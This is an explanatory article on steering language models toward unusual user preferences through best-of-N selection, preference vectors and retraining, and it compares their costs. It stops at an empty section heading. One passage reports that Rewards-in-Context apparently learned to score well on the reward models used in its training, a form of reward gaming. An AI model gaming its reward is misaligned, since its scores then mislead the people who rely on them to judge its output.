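# Steering Language Models toward Out-of-Distribution Preferences by Sampling and Selecting Responses

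## What an out-of-distribution preference is, and what can be done without retraining

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Before release, developers usually tune the model on people's judgements of its responses, so it leans toward the kind of response those people liked. Its responses may not suit a user who wants exhaustive or very terse answers if the tuning data came mostly from people with other tastes.

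A *target preference* is what a particular user wants from a response. It can take the form of weights on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, a written description, or a few example choices. An *out-of-distribution preference* is a target preference unlike those used to tune the model. One way to meet such a preference without retraining is to sample several responses to the same prompt, score each for how well it fits the preference, and return the highest scorer.

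### How preference tuning arrives at an average user

A pretrained model has only learned to continue text. Developers first give it good responses to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then turn to comparisons. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, survey the usual recipes. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It gives each response $y$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two of these numbers into a probability:

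$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts $r$ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The reward model then guides further tuning of the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation pushes the model toward high-reward responses and penalises it for drifting far from its starting point. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler: sample several responses, keep the one with the highest reward, train the model to imitate it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Let $g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the model in training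 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, so that $g(y)$ measures how much more probable training has made the response $y$. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+) - g(y^-)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. In words, the chosen response should gain probability relative to the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta\,g(y)$ in the place of the reward. These remain ordinary stages in building a model: *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists SFT, DPO and RLHF among the steps that modern systems go through.

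The methods above fit one reward to everybody's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss to the choices of a mixed group of annotators ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another option.

Suppose 100 annotators compare a short, a medium and a long answer, and every pair comes up equally often. Forty rank the answers short, medium, long, and another forty rank them in the opposite order. The other twenty like medium best and split evenly between short and long for second place. The medium answer beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60, while short and long get 0.45 each. The reward model ranks the medium answer first, although 80 of the 100 annotators prefer a different one.

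*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this result to the sense that a tuned model is "the safe average", which may come from the loss function as well as from deliberate safety tuning. Borda count can also reject an option that most voters rank first, so the average may not be the majority's favourite. However, the theorem is about the reward model, so how closely a tuned language model follows its reward, and how badly an unusual user fares as a result, must be measured.

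### Preference vectors

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, make the same complaint about the "average user" and respond with Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which splits the reward into parts. The reward model is Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, plus a layer that outputs ten numbers, one per attribute. They trained it by regression on two collections of rated responses. In HelpSteer, human labellers had rated 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts on five further scales. The trained model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a list of scores, $r(x,y) = \langle r_1, \dots, r_k \rangle$, instead of the single score used in ordinary preference tuning.

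A user's preference becomes a list of weights $v = \langle v_1, \dots, v_k \rangle$, one per attribute, scaled so that the squares of the weights sum to 1. This is the *preference vector*. The *target score* of a response is the weighted sum

$$v \cdot r(x,y) = v_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + v_k r_k(x,y)$$

Fixing the length of $v$ doesn't change which response scores highest, since that depends only on the ratios between weights. With two attributes, each preference is then a point on a circle and can be described by an angle. If the attributes are helpfulness and verbosity, a user at 0° cares only about helpfulness, a user at a positive angle also prefers longer responses, and a user at a negative angle also prefers shorter ones.

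Two users ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* and receive the same two responses. The scores are invented and use DPA's scale of 0 to 100.

| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Target score for $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ | Target score for $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a full page | 70 | 60 | 56 + 36 = 92 | 56 − 36 = 20 |
| B, one paragraph | 62 | 30 | 49.6 + 18 = 67.6 | 49.6 − 18 = 31.6 |

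The user with weights (0.8, 0.6) prefers A, and the user with weights (0.8, −0.6) prefers B. They agree on every fact about the responses and put the same weight on helpfulness. The preference switches at an angle of about −15°, where A's 8-point lead in helpfulness exactly cancels its extra 30 points of verbosity. No single reward can match both users' rankings, because it has to put either A or B first.

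Scoring responses this way is half of DPA. The other half trains a language model to write differently for different vectors:

1. For each prompt, draw five preference vectors at random.
2. For each vector, have the model write 16 responses, with the weights stated in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message).
3. Compute the target scores, keep the best response and throw away the other 15.
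4. Fine-tune the model to produce the kept response when it sees that prompt with that vector.

Wang and colleagues ran four rounds of this, each taking about 60 GPU-hours of training. They had no model that could follow a preference vector yet, so for the first round they sampled 80 responses per prompt from a model trained with SteerLM, an earlier method that teaches a model to hit requested attribute scores. The finished model is easy to use because the preference goes in the system prompt. In the model card, Wang gives the example of a user at −15°, whose system prompt asks for a response that maximises helpfulness times 97 plus verbosity times −26.

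On 2,000 held-out prompts, the DPA models offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than the SFT, DPO and SteerLM models, according to DPA's own reward model. The advantage was smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4-turbo compares responses with reference answers. There, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo differ in which responses they rate highly. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that any method that selects responses with one scorer may do less well when a different scorer evaluates them.

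### The preference coverage gap

Wang and colleagues sampled the angles of their vectors uniformly between −45° and 0°, so the model never trained on a request for *more* verbosity. They chose this range because helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, so a model trained for helpfulness gets wordier anyway. The user with weights (0.8, 0.6) is at about +37°, well outside the training range.

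Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, give this situation a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{V}_{\text{user}}$ be the set of all possible preference vectors and $\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}}$ the subset that appeared in training. Let $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}})$ be everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training vector. The *preference coverage gap* is what remains:

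$$\text{Gap} = \mathcal{V}_{\text{user}} \setminus \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}})$$

For DPA, with $\epsilon$ set at 10° for illustration, the covered stretch runs from −55° to +10°. Among preferences that give helpfulness a positive weight, that leaves 115° out of 180° in the gap, or nearly two thirds. This fraction depends on $\epsilon$ and measures the range of possible preferences rather than how many people hold them, so a gap at +80° matters little if hardly anyone has that preference. Mao and colleagues test directions from +10° to +45°, all past the edge of DPA's training range.

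The definition fits less well when a model was never trained on preference vectors. Mao and colleagues also run experiments on Zephyr-7B-Beta, tuned with DPO, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, tuned with SFT, neither of which has a literal $\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}}$. We can think of their training data as clustering around some typical preference, but nobody has measured where that cluster lies, so calling +45° "further out" than +10° is more of an assumption for these models than for DPA.

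Preference coverage is easy to confuse with *response coverage*, which is how much probability the *generator* (the language model that writes the candidates) gives to responses that satisfy the target preference. If "satisfy" means a target score of at least $\tau$, then response coverage for a prompt $x$ is

$$P_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, v \cdot r(x,y) \ge \tau \,\right]$$

Preference coverage depends on which preferences went into training, while response coverage depends on what the generator is likely to write for this prompt, so it is possible to have one without the other. DPA's training skipped positive verbosity weights because helpful responses tend to be long anyway. The user at +37° therefore falls in the preference coverage gap, but may still find plenty of suitable responses among a handful of samples.

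Conversely, choosing among samples achieves little when response coverage is close to zero, however familiar the preference was in training. Wang and colleagues criticise SteerLM because a user may ask it for maximum helpfulness and minimum verbosity on a prompt where the two are incompatible. For example, a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a few words may not exist, and the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable when the request is impossible. A preference vector avoids the impossible request because it only ranks the sampled responses, but it doesn't make a good one more likely to appear.

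### New weights and new attributes

A preference can be unusual in two ways, which call for different fixes. Both depend on the *scorer*, which is whatever rates candidate responses against the target preference, such as DPA's reward model. The user may want a new weighting of attributes that the scorer already rates, or may care about an attribute that it has never rated.

The scorer rates a short, fixed list of attributes. Wang's model card for DPA's reward model lists its ten outputs in order: HelpSteer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then UltraFeedback's overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, a far larger reward model, rates only the five HelpSteer attributes. With either model, a user who wants simple but scrupulously correct explanations can put a negative weight on complexity and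 a large positive weight on correctness. The target score is then a weighted sum of the ratings, which requires no training.

A user who is learning English might want answers without idioms. Neither list has an entry for idioms, so no choice of weights can express this preference. Complexity might serve as a rough proxy, but a simple response can still be full of idioms. This user needs a different scorer, such as a language model that reads a description of the preference and judges candidates against it. Mao and colleagues' definition does not cover this case, because $\mathcal{V}_{\text{user}}$ contains only weightings of the known attributes. They also assume that the reward model gives meaningful scores in every direction, including the out-of-distribution ones. That is a fair starting assumption for a new weighting, because the attribute scores stay the same and only their weighted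 sum changes. It does not apply to an unrated attribute, which has no scores.

The reward model's scores contain errors even on familiar attributes, and a new weighting can magnify them. The model card gives an example from HelpSteer, a response listing synonyms for "beautiful". On the dataset's scale of 0 to 4, the reward model predicts 2.9 for helpfulness, where the human rating was 3, but 1.3 for verbosity, where the human rating was 2. The verbosity error would matter much more to a user who weights verbosity heavily than to one who cares mostly about helpfulness. A single example is weak evidence about the average error.

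The order of the outputs also matters. Mao and colleagues use the same reward model, and their appendix describes taking the first output as helpfulness and the sixth as verbosity. On Wang's list, verbosity is the fifth output and the sixth is UltraFeedback's overall score. The confusion probably comes from the reward model's input prompt, which mentions six attributes and puts verbosity last. If their code does what the appendix describes, they applied the weight intended for verbosity to the overall score, and so did not select responses for the stated preference.

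### Generating first and selecting afterwards

Steps 2 and 3 of DPA's training loop, which sample responses and keep the one with the best target score, can substitute for retraining. A system can run these steps when a user sends a prompt and return the selected response to the user instead of adding it to a training set, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. This is called *generate-then-select*, and the set of sampled responses is the *candidate pool*.

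*Best-of-N* is the plainest version. The generator writes $N$ responses independently from one prompt, and the scorer picks

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} v \cdot r(x, y_i)$$

Suppose we add a third summary of *Romeo and Juliet* to the earlier pair: C, a single sentence with helpfulness 40 and verbosity 10. For the user with weights (0.8, −0.6), C scores 32 − 6 = 26, so best-of-3 still returns the one-paragraph response B, which scores 31.6. This user prefers short responses but also values helpfulness, and C loses more by being less helpful than it gains by being shorter. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.6), best-of-3 selects the full-page response from the same pool. One set of samples can serve both users, provided the generator's prompt contained neither user's weights.

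The weights often go into the prompt. In Mao and colleagues' best-of-5 baseline, the system prompt states the target preference vector for all five draws, and the scorer uses the same vector to pick the winner. Their method, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), prompts each draw with a slightly different vector but still uses the target vector to pick the winner. In both cases, the target preference can enter at two separate points, when the model generates responses and when the scorer chooses among them. Selection might help because an out-of-distribution preference may cause trouble for the generator but not for the scorer.

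People call these procedures "training-free", but they can still depend on trained models. Gao and colleagues define training-free alignment as leaving the language model's parameters unchanged, which allows training elsewhere in the system. Their survey includes Aligner, which trains a separate model to rewrite the first model's responses. Best-of-N with DPA's reward model is training-free in the same limited sense. The generator stays fixed, but somebody first had to fit the reward model to nearly 300,000 rated responses. A user with a new weighting needs no further training. A user with an unrated attribute may still need some if no existing scorer can judge that attribute.

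Other training-free methods intervene while the text is being generated. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, compute the next-token probabilities with and without an instruction describing the desired behaviour, then exaggerate the difference, more strongly when an outside evaluator gave the model's first attempt a low score. They report large average gains in helpfulness across eight open models, though GPT-4.1 both supplied the scores that steered generation and judged the results. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* similarly compares a preference-tuned model with its earlier version at each token, and favours the tokens that tuning made more likely. Activation steering adjusts the model's internal states, usually by adding a vector extracted beforehand. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, point out that methods acting during generation often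 need access to a model's internals, which rules out many commercial systems. SDA needs at least the token probabilities. Generate-then-select needs only finished text, so it works with any generator that will answer the same prompt more than once. However, it spends computation on responses that it then discards, which is why Xia and Deng object to best-of-N. It can also select a rare kind of response only if the generator produces one, whereas changing token probabilities can make such responses common.

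## When to sample and select, and when to retrain

Sampling and selecting takes extra compute on every query, while retraining takes a lot of compute at the start and little afterwards. Retraining therefore uses less compute in total when enough queries share a preference. Which method gives better responses depends on whether the generator already produces suitable ones often enough for a small pool to contain one.

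### What retraining takes and what it offers

Retraining for a new preference requires collecting examples or comparisons that express it, and a user with unusual tastes has usually left few. It also requires choosing how to run the training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) lists the decisions that every supervised run requires: the learning rate, batch size, optimiser, number of passes over the data, the data itself, and whether to update all the weights or train a small add-on (LoRA). O'Neill and colleagues, who work at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, observe that people typically rediscover these settings for each new model and dataset.

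A retrained model serves one preference. The developer must retrain when the user's wants change or when moving to a newer base model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Preference Orchestrator* that developing a separate model for each combination of preferences is resource-intensive. Some developers cannot retrain at all, because their interface to the model returns text but does not expose the weights.

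Training data is easier to get if a good scorer exists, because the scorer can be used to pick examples from the model's own responses, as in DPA. When no scorer can judge the preference, both retraining and sampling with selection need extra work.

One advantage of retraining is that the new model answers each query with a single generation. Selection has to generate several responses and score them, and the user waits longer for the first word because the scorer compares finished responses. Retraining can also make a rare kind of response common. If one response in a thousand satisfies the user, a sample of five will include a satisfying one only about 0.5% of the time.

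### The break-even number of queries

Let $T$ be the one-off cost of retraining, $g$ the cost of generating a response, $s$ the cost of scoring one, and $k$ the number of candidates per query. Over $Q$ queries, selection costs $Qk(g+s)$ and retraining costs $T + Qg$. These are equal when

$$Q = \frac{T}{(k-1)g + ks}$$

The denominator is the extra cost of selection per query, which consists of $k-1$ generations that nobody reads and $k$ scorings.

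Suppose retraining costs 500 dollars, generating a response costs 0.2 cents and scoring one costs 0.02 cents. Selecting from five candidates then costs 0.9 cents more per query than generating a single response, so retraining pays for itself after about 55,600 queries. That would take more than seven years for one person asking 20 questions a day, but about 11 days for a support assistant answering 5,000.

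The answer is sensitive to the size of the pool. With the same illustrative prices:

| Candidates per query | Extra cost per query (cents) | Break-even (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 208,300 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 55,600 |
| 16 | 3.32 | 15,100 |
| 128 | 27.96 | 1,800 |

If a language-model judge costs as much per response as the generator, the break-even for five candidates halves from 55,600 queries to about 27,800. The queries also have to arrive before the retrained model goes out of date. A developer who changes generators every six months would need about 300 queries a day to reach 55,600.

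A developer who doesn't know how many queries will come, as is usually the case, can use selection until the extra spending reaches $T$ and then retrain. This avoids an unnecessary training run if the queries stop earlier, but if they continue, the developer will have spent $2T$ when retraining on the first day would have cost $T$. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem (whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how often you will ski), and no deterministic rule has a better worst case than paying double.

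All of this assumes that the retrained model's single response is as good as the best of $k$ samples. If it is worse, the saving comes with lower-quality responses, and if it is better, retraining may be worthwhile long before the break-even point.

Mao and colleagues measured the time and memory that selection takes. They ran RPS and best-of-5 with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 100 prompts from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, using preference vectors at 25° and 40°. Each method took 4.67 hours to generate 1,000 responses on an A100-class GPU, or 16.8 seconds per response, and used up to 14.7 GB of memory. Generating five responses in sequence therefore takes 84 seconds per prompt. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait, but the GPU would still have to produce all five. Choosing the nearby vectors for RPS added less than a millisecond per direction. They do not report scoring time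 separately, so the measurements give a value for $g$ but not for $s$.

The two totals agree to within 0.01%, which is less than two seconds in 4.67 hours. Sampled responses vary in length, so this is surprisingly close unless every generation ran to the same fixed length. The broad conclusion is still plausible because both methods generate five responses per prompt. However, a production server might show a difference. Best-of-5 uses the same prompt five times, so the server can process it once and reuse the result. RPS changes the weights in the system prompt for each draw, so the server has to reprocess everything after them. If a user attaches a long document, this could add noticeable processing time.

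### Many preferences, one model

Suppose 100 groups of users each want a different weighting of the same attributes. If each group gets its own retrained model, each model has to reach the break-even point separately. At the illustrative prices, that takes about 55,600 queries per group, or 5.56 million in total. Demand is rarely spread so evenly. If one group sends 60,000 queries and the other 99 send 500 each, it makes sense to retrain for the first group and use selection for the rest.

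A *preference-conditioned* model, like DPA, reads the preference weights from its prompt, so one training run can serve many preferences and every group's queries count toward the same break-even total. If that run cost 2,000 dollars, it would break even at about 222,000 queries overall, or 2,200 per group.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, report training times for LLaMA-2-7B with two objectives, harmlessness and helpfulness. Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings of these objectives took 101.94 GPU-hours on an A100, or about 9.3 hours per model. Their own method, MAESTRO, trains one preference-conditioned model to cover the whole range of weightings. This took 8.95 hours, slightly less than the average for a model trained on one weighting.

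Comparing these hours with the generation times from Mao and colleagues gives a rough break-even in GPU time. MAESTRO's run lasted about 32,200 seconds, while best-of-5 spends an extra 67 seconds per query on generation, so the extra generation would match the run's GPU time after about 480 queries. This is far below 55,600, and probably too low, because Mao and colleagues seem to have generated responses one at a time, whereas a busy server handles many requests together. If that cut the GPU time per generation by a factor of 20, the break-even would rise to about 9,600 queries. GPU time is also only part of $T$. At an illustrative 2 dollars per GPU-hour, MAESTRO's run would cost about 18 dollars, so most of a 500-dollar bill would go on data, staff time and failed attempts.

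A preference-conditioned model still needs someone to state the weights. Liu and colleagues argue that users struggle to do this, so they train a small network, the Preference Orchestrator, to infer the weights from the prompt. They create its training targets by scoring responses that annotators preferred in existing data with several reward models, then converting the scores into weights that sum to 1. This gives a sensible default for users with no particular preference. It is less suited to users with unusual preferences, because the inferred weights reflect what the annotators liked, and two people who type the same prompt get the same weights.

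### Training against the hardest preferences

A developer can also try to close the preference coverage gap during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data, so a rare preference has little influence. *Distributionally robust optimisation* instead considers a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that the model might face, and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

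Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $z$ for an example and $\ell$ for the loss.

Suppose 90% of users are typical and 10% are unusual. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on typical users and 0.9 on unusual ones, while model B has a loss of 0.35 on everyone. A has the lower average loss, 0.27 against 0.35, so ordinary training favours it. If $\mathcal{U}$ includes distributions with up to 50% unusual users, A's worst-case loss is 0.55 and B's is still 0.35, so robust training favours B, even though its loss on typical users is higher. The guarantee covers only the distributions in $\mathcal{U}$, and a developer who has not thought of a preference may well leave it out. Mao and colleagues consider robust training effective, but object that it often needs costly retraining and may still miss some individual preferences.

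MAESTRO applies the same idea to preference vectors. Its prompts state the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning uses the weighted sum of the model's scores as the reward. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to 1, with one parameter per objective. With two objectives, parameters (1, 1) make every split equally likely, (5, 5) favour even splits, and (0.5, 0.5) favour lopsided ones.

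Lee and colleagues found that no fixed choice among these worked everywhere. Of the three, (5, 5) gave the best results for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the parameters as it trains:

1. Draw eight weightings from the current distribution and have the model answer a prompt under each.
2. Compare the answers with one another on each objective, and combine these relative scores using the weights that each answer was meant to follow.
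3. Change the parameters so that weightings with low combined scores become more likely.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and update the model on them with proximal policy optimisation.

Step 3 multiplies each parameter $\alpha_i$ by $e^{-\eta \hat{g}_i}$, where $\hat{g}_i$ estimates how much the average combined score would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Step 2 uses relative scores so that no objective dominates just because its reward model outputs larger numbers.

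On two assistant datasets and a summarisation task, MAESTRO matched or beat most of the five methods Lee and colleagues tested it against, including separate training for each weighting. The exception was humour against helpfulness, where Bone Soups, which merges the weights of several specialised models, did about as well. When Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead. The scores of Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model on prompts containing target reward values, fell sharply, apparently because it had learned to score well on the reward models used in its training. None of the five methods selects among several samples, so the paper doesn't directly compare MAESTRO with best-of-N.

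MAESTRO's weights cannot be negative, so a user who wants helpful but short responses (−15° in DPA's terms) would need brevity as a separate objective. The adversary searches only among weightings of the two or three objectives used in training. To test a new objective, Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one of the assistant pairs and changed only the prompt's opening, which names and describes the objectives, to match the other pair. The trained model's responses covered four to five times the range of the untrained base model's responses to the same prompts. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn to follow stated weights in general, although only one of the two objectives was new because both pairs include helpfulness.

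### Selection and fine-tuning on the same task

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested prompting, best-of-N and reinforcement learning on requests to rewrite a text. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request such as "make this more formal but shorter" corresponds to a target set of scores, and the *steering error* is the distance between the target and the rewritten text's scores. They spread the targets evenly across the possible combinations of scores, so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones.

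Models did worse on requests that went against the usual pattern. Llama-3.3-70B's median steering error was 0.404 when asked to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. More detailed prompts brought models closer to the amount of change requested, but unwanted changes to other attributes remained severe.

With best-of-N sampling from four candidates, the small Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 GPT-4.1 reached with a single response. Further gains took many more samples, since doubling the number of candidates lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

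Chang and colleagues then trained the same 8B model by reinforcement learning, with steering error as the penalty, and tested it on 64 new texts with 16 goals each. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality. The means were:

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one response | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
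| Trained model, one response | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Miscalibration measures how far the text over- or undershoots in the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change. On average, the original model's error was almost as large as the requested change, and in 13% of cases it copied the text. Side effects measure how much of the text's movement was at right angles to the requested direction.

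One response from the trained model had a little over half the error of the best of 128 from the original model. The comparison favored selection, because Chang and colleagues chose each winner by its true steering error. A real scorer only estimates how well a response fits, so it could not have done better with those samples. At the illustrative prices above, training would also become cheaper than sampling 128 candidates per query after about 1,800 queries. Selection looks weak here on both cost and quality, but the experiment covers only one small model, two attributes and a goal that a formula can measure exactly.

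After training, the model's side effects were slightly worse than before. Chang and colleagues point out that the gap in side effects between ordinary requests and those that go against the usual pattern shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, which they take as a sign of more independent control over the two attributes. However, the gap closed mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for ordinary requests, while they barely changed for unusual ones, from 0.330 to 0.317. A user with an unusual request benefits from the better calibration but still gets nearly as many unwanted changes.

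*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches theoretically and is less favourable to fine-tuning. It studies a toy language model that writes strings of $L$ bits, where each prompt has one correct string. Supervised fine-tuning learns to predict the next bit from $n$ correct examples. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and trains a scorer on $n$ of its responses, each labelled right or wrong. The theory requires response coverage above zero, meaning that the generator answers correctly with probability at least some $\alpha > 0$.

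When the model being trained can represent the correct rule and the examples are clean, fine-tuning has the better guarantee. Its failure rate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d \log L}{n}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the class of possible models is. For best-of-N, when only the last bit counts, the corresponding bound is

$$\frac{d\,L \log n}{n \cdot (-\log(1-\alpha))}$$

The length $L$ now appears directly instead of through its logarithm, and Somerstep and colleagues prove that this dependence is sometimes unavoidable. The case for fine-tuning is therefore stronger when responses are longer.

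The ranking can reverse when the model cannot represent the correct rule exactly. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case where fine-tuning gets the last bit wrong every time, even though one of the available models would get it right every time. This happens because fine-tuning uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each bit from the correct earlier bits, whereas in use it predicts from the bits it has already generated. Training can then select a model that makes few mistakes when the earlier bits are correct but does badly after its first error. Best-of-N avoids this because it leaves the generator unchanged. It can also need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data are noisy.

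These are worst cases, and a preference usually allows many good responses instead of one correct string. Best-of-N also has to learn its scorer from scratch here. That is a fair assumption for a user who cares about an unrated attribute, but it overstates the work needed for a user who wants a new weighting of rated attributes, because that scorer already exists.

The theory is compatible with the results from Chang and colleagues because the two studies mean different things by fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote, so it does not involve teacher forcing. An experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on school mathematics problems motivated the work of Somerstep and colleagues. In that experiment, sampling solutions and choosing among them with a trained scorer overtook supervised fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew. Together, these results suggest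 that selection competes well with imitating good examples, but less well with reinforcement learning on an accurate measure of the goal.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

When many queries share a preference, a developer can train the generator to produce directly what selection would have chosen. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a model learns to reproduce the output of a more expensive procedure. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work out what such a model should aim for. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the generator's probability of writing the response $y$, and let $Q(y)$ be the share of its responses that score lower than $y$. Best-of-N returns $y$ with probability close to

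$$N\,Q(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Selecting the best of eight candidates makes a response at the very top of the range 8 times as likely as before and a median response 16 times less likely. The selected response beats a single fresh draw with probability $N/(N+1)$, or 89% for eight candidates, if the same scorer compares the two. Gui and colleagues prove that no other way of reweighting the generator's responses gets a win rate more than one percentage point higher at the same Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from the original model.

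The simplest way to imitate best-of-N is to fine-tune on the winners. Gui and colleagues found that this brought only marginal improvement, because it makes poor use of the data. Their method, BoNBoN, also learns from the losers. For each prompt it takes the best response $y^+$ and the worst response $y^-$ out of $N$. Writing $h(y)$ for the gain in log-probability that DPO also uses, the loss is

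$$-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\big[h(y^+) - h(y^-) - c_N\big]^2$$

The first term is ordinary imitation of the winner. The second pushes the winner's gain over the loser toward a target $c_N$, which comes from the formula for best-of-N:

$$c_N = (N-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

For two candidates the target is 1, and for eight it is about 18. If the second term is used alone, training can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability shifted toward very long responses. The first term prevents this by keeping the winner likely. They set $\lambda$ to 0.005, which gives both terms roughly equal influence.

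In tests on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with dialogue and summarisation tasks, BoNBoN reached high win rates against the starting model with little change in response length. DPO and a related method, IPO, could reach similar win rates, but only with much larger changes in length, in some cases nearly doubling the average. For a user who cares about verbosity, this side effect could easily outweigh the improvement. The same reward model was used to rank the training responses and score the results, so these win rates show how well BoNBoN imitates selection by that model, but not whether people would agree with its scores.

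To distil a target preference, a developer would rank the candidates by target score instead of a general reward. Gui and colleagues did not try this, but the loss does not depend on what the ranking measures. Drawing and scoring eight candidates for each of 10,000 prompts would cost 176 dollars at the illustrative prices. A service that already uses best-of-N could save its candidates and scores as it runs and use them if it later retrains. Candidates from RPS are less suitable because the value of $c_N$ assumes independent draws from a single prompt, whereas RPS draws each candidate from a different prompt. The developer would therefore have to tune $c_N$ by experiment.

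Distillation trains the generator to write more often what it already writes occasionally. If no candidate in the pool suits the user, BoNBoN will train the model to produce the least bad one. Repeating the process may improve the responses further, since each round samples from an improved model. DPA trained in repeated rounds but used only the best responses, and the results from Gui and colleagues suggest that the worst responses would have been worth keeping too.

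## Generating candidates from neighbouring preferences

Best-of-N generates every candidate from the same prompt, so if the model handles that prompt badly, all N candidates are worse. This may happen when the prompt states an out-of-distribution preference. Mao and colleagues designed RPS to avoid this problem by prompting for a slightly different preference with each candidate, ideally one that the model handles better.

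A response to a neighbouring preference may follow its prompt better than a response to the target preference would, but it aims at slightly the wrong goal. RPS improves on best-of-N only if the gain in quality outweighs the loss from this mismatch, or if the varied prompts help in some other way.

### The algorithm

RPS takes a prompt $x$, a target preference vector $v_t$, a number of candidates $k$ and a maximum angle $\theta_{\max}$. Mao and colleagues mostly use $k = 5$ and $\theta_{\max} = 30°$. The steps are:

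1. List preference vectors within $\theta_{\max}$ of the target and keep the $k$ closest. The angle between a vector $v_i$ and the target is $\arccos(v_i \cdot v_t)$.
2. For each vector $v_i$ that remains, write its weights into the system prompt and generate one response $y_i$.
3. Score every response against the target, and return the one with the highest $v_t \cdot r(x, y_i)$.

In its last step, RPS returns the candidate with the highest score, even if it is nothing like the other four. Mao and colleagues call this "consensus selection", but it doesn't depend on agreement among the candidates, as self-consistency does. In that earlier method, which they cite, a model samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common answer.

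The system prompt in step 2 uses DPA's formula, with each weight multiplied by 100 and rounded. A 45° target gives 71 and 71, and a neighbour at 15° gives 97 and 26. Wang's card for the DPA model recommends a longer opening sentence than the one in RPS. Zephyr-7B-Beta and Mistral-7B-Instruct were never trained on such prompts. In one example from Mao and colleagues, Zephyr apparently took the formula to be part of the question. Asked for synonyms of "beautiful", it listed 50 and noted that the "weightage" of each may vary.

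### One prompt with five neighbours

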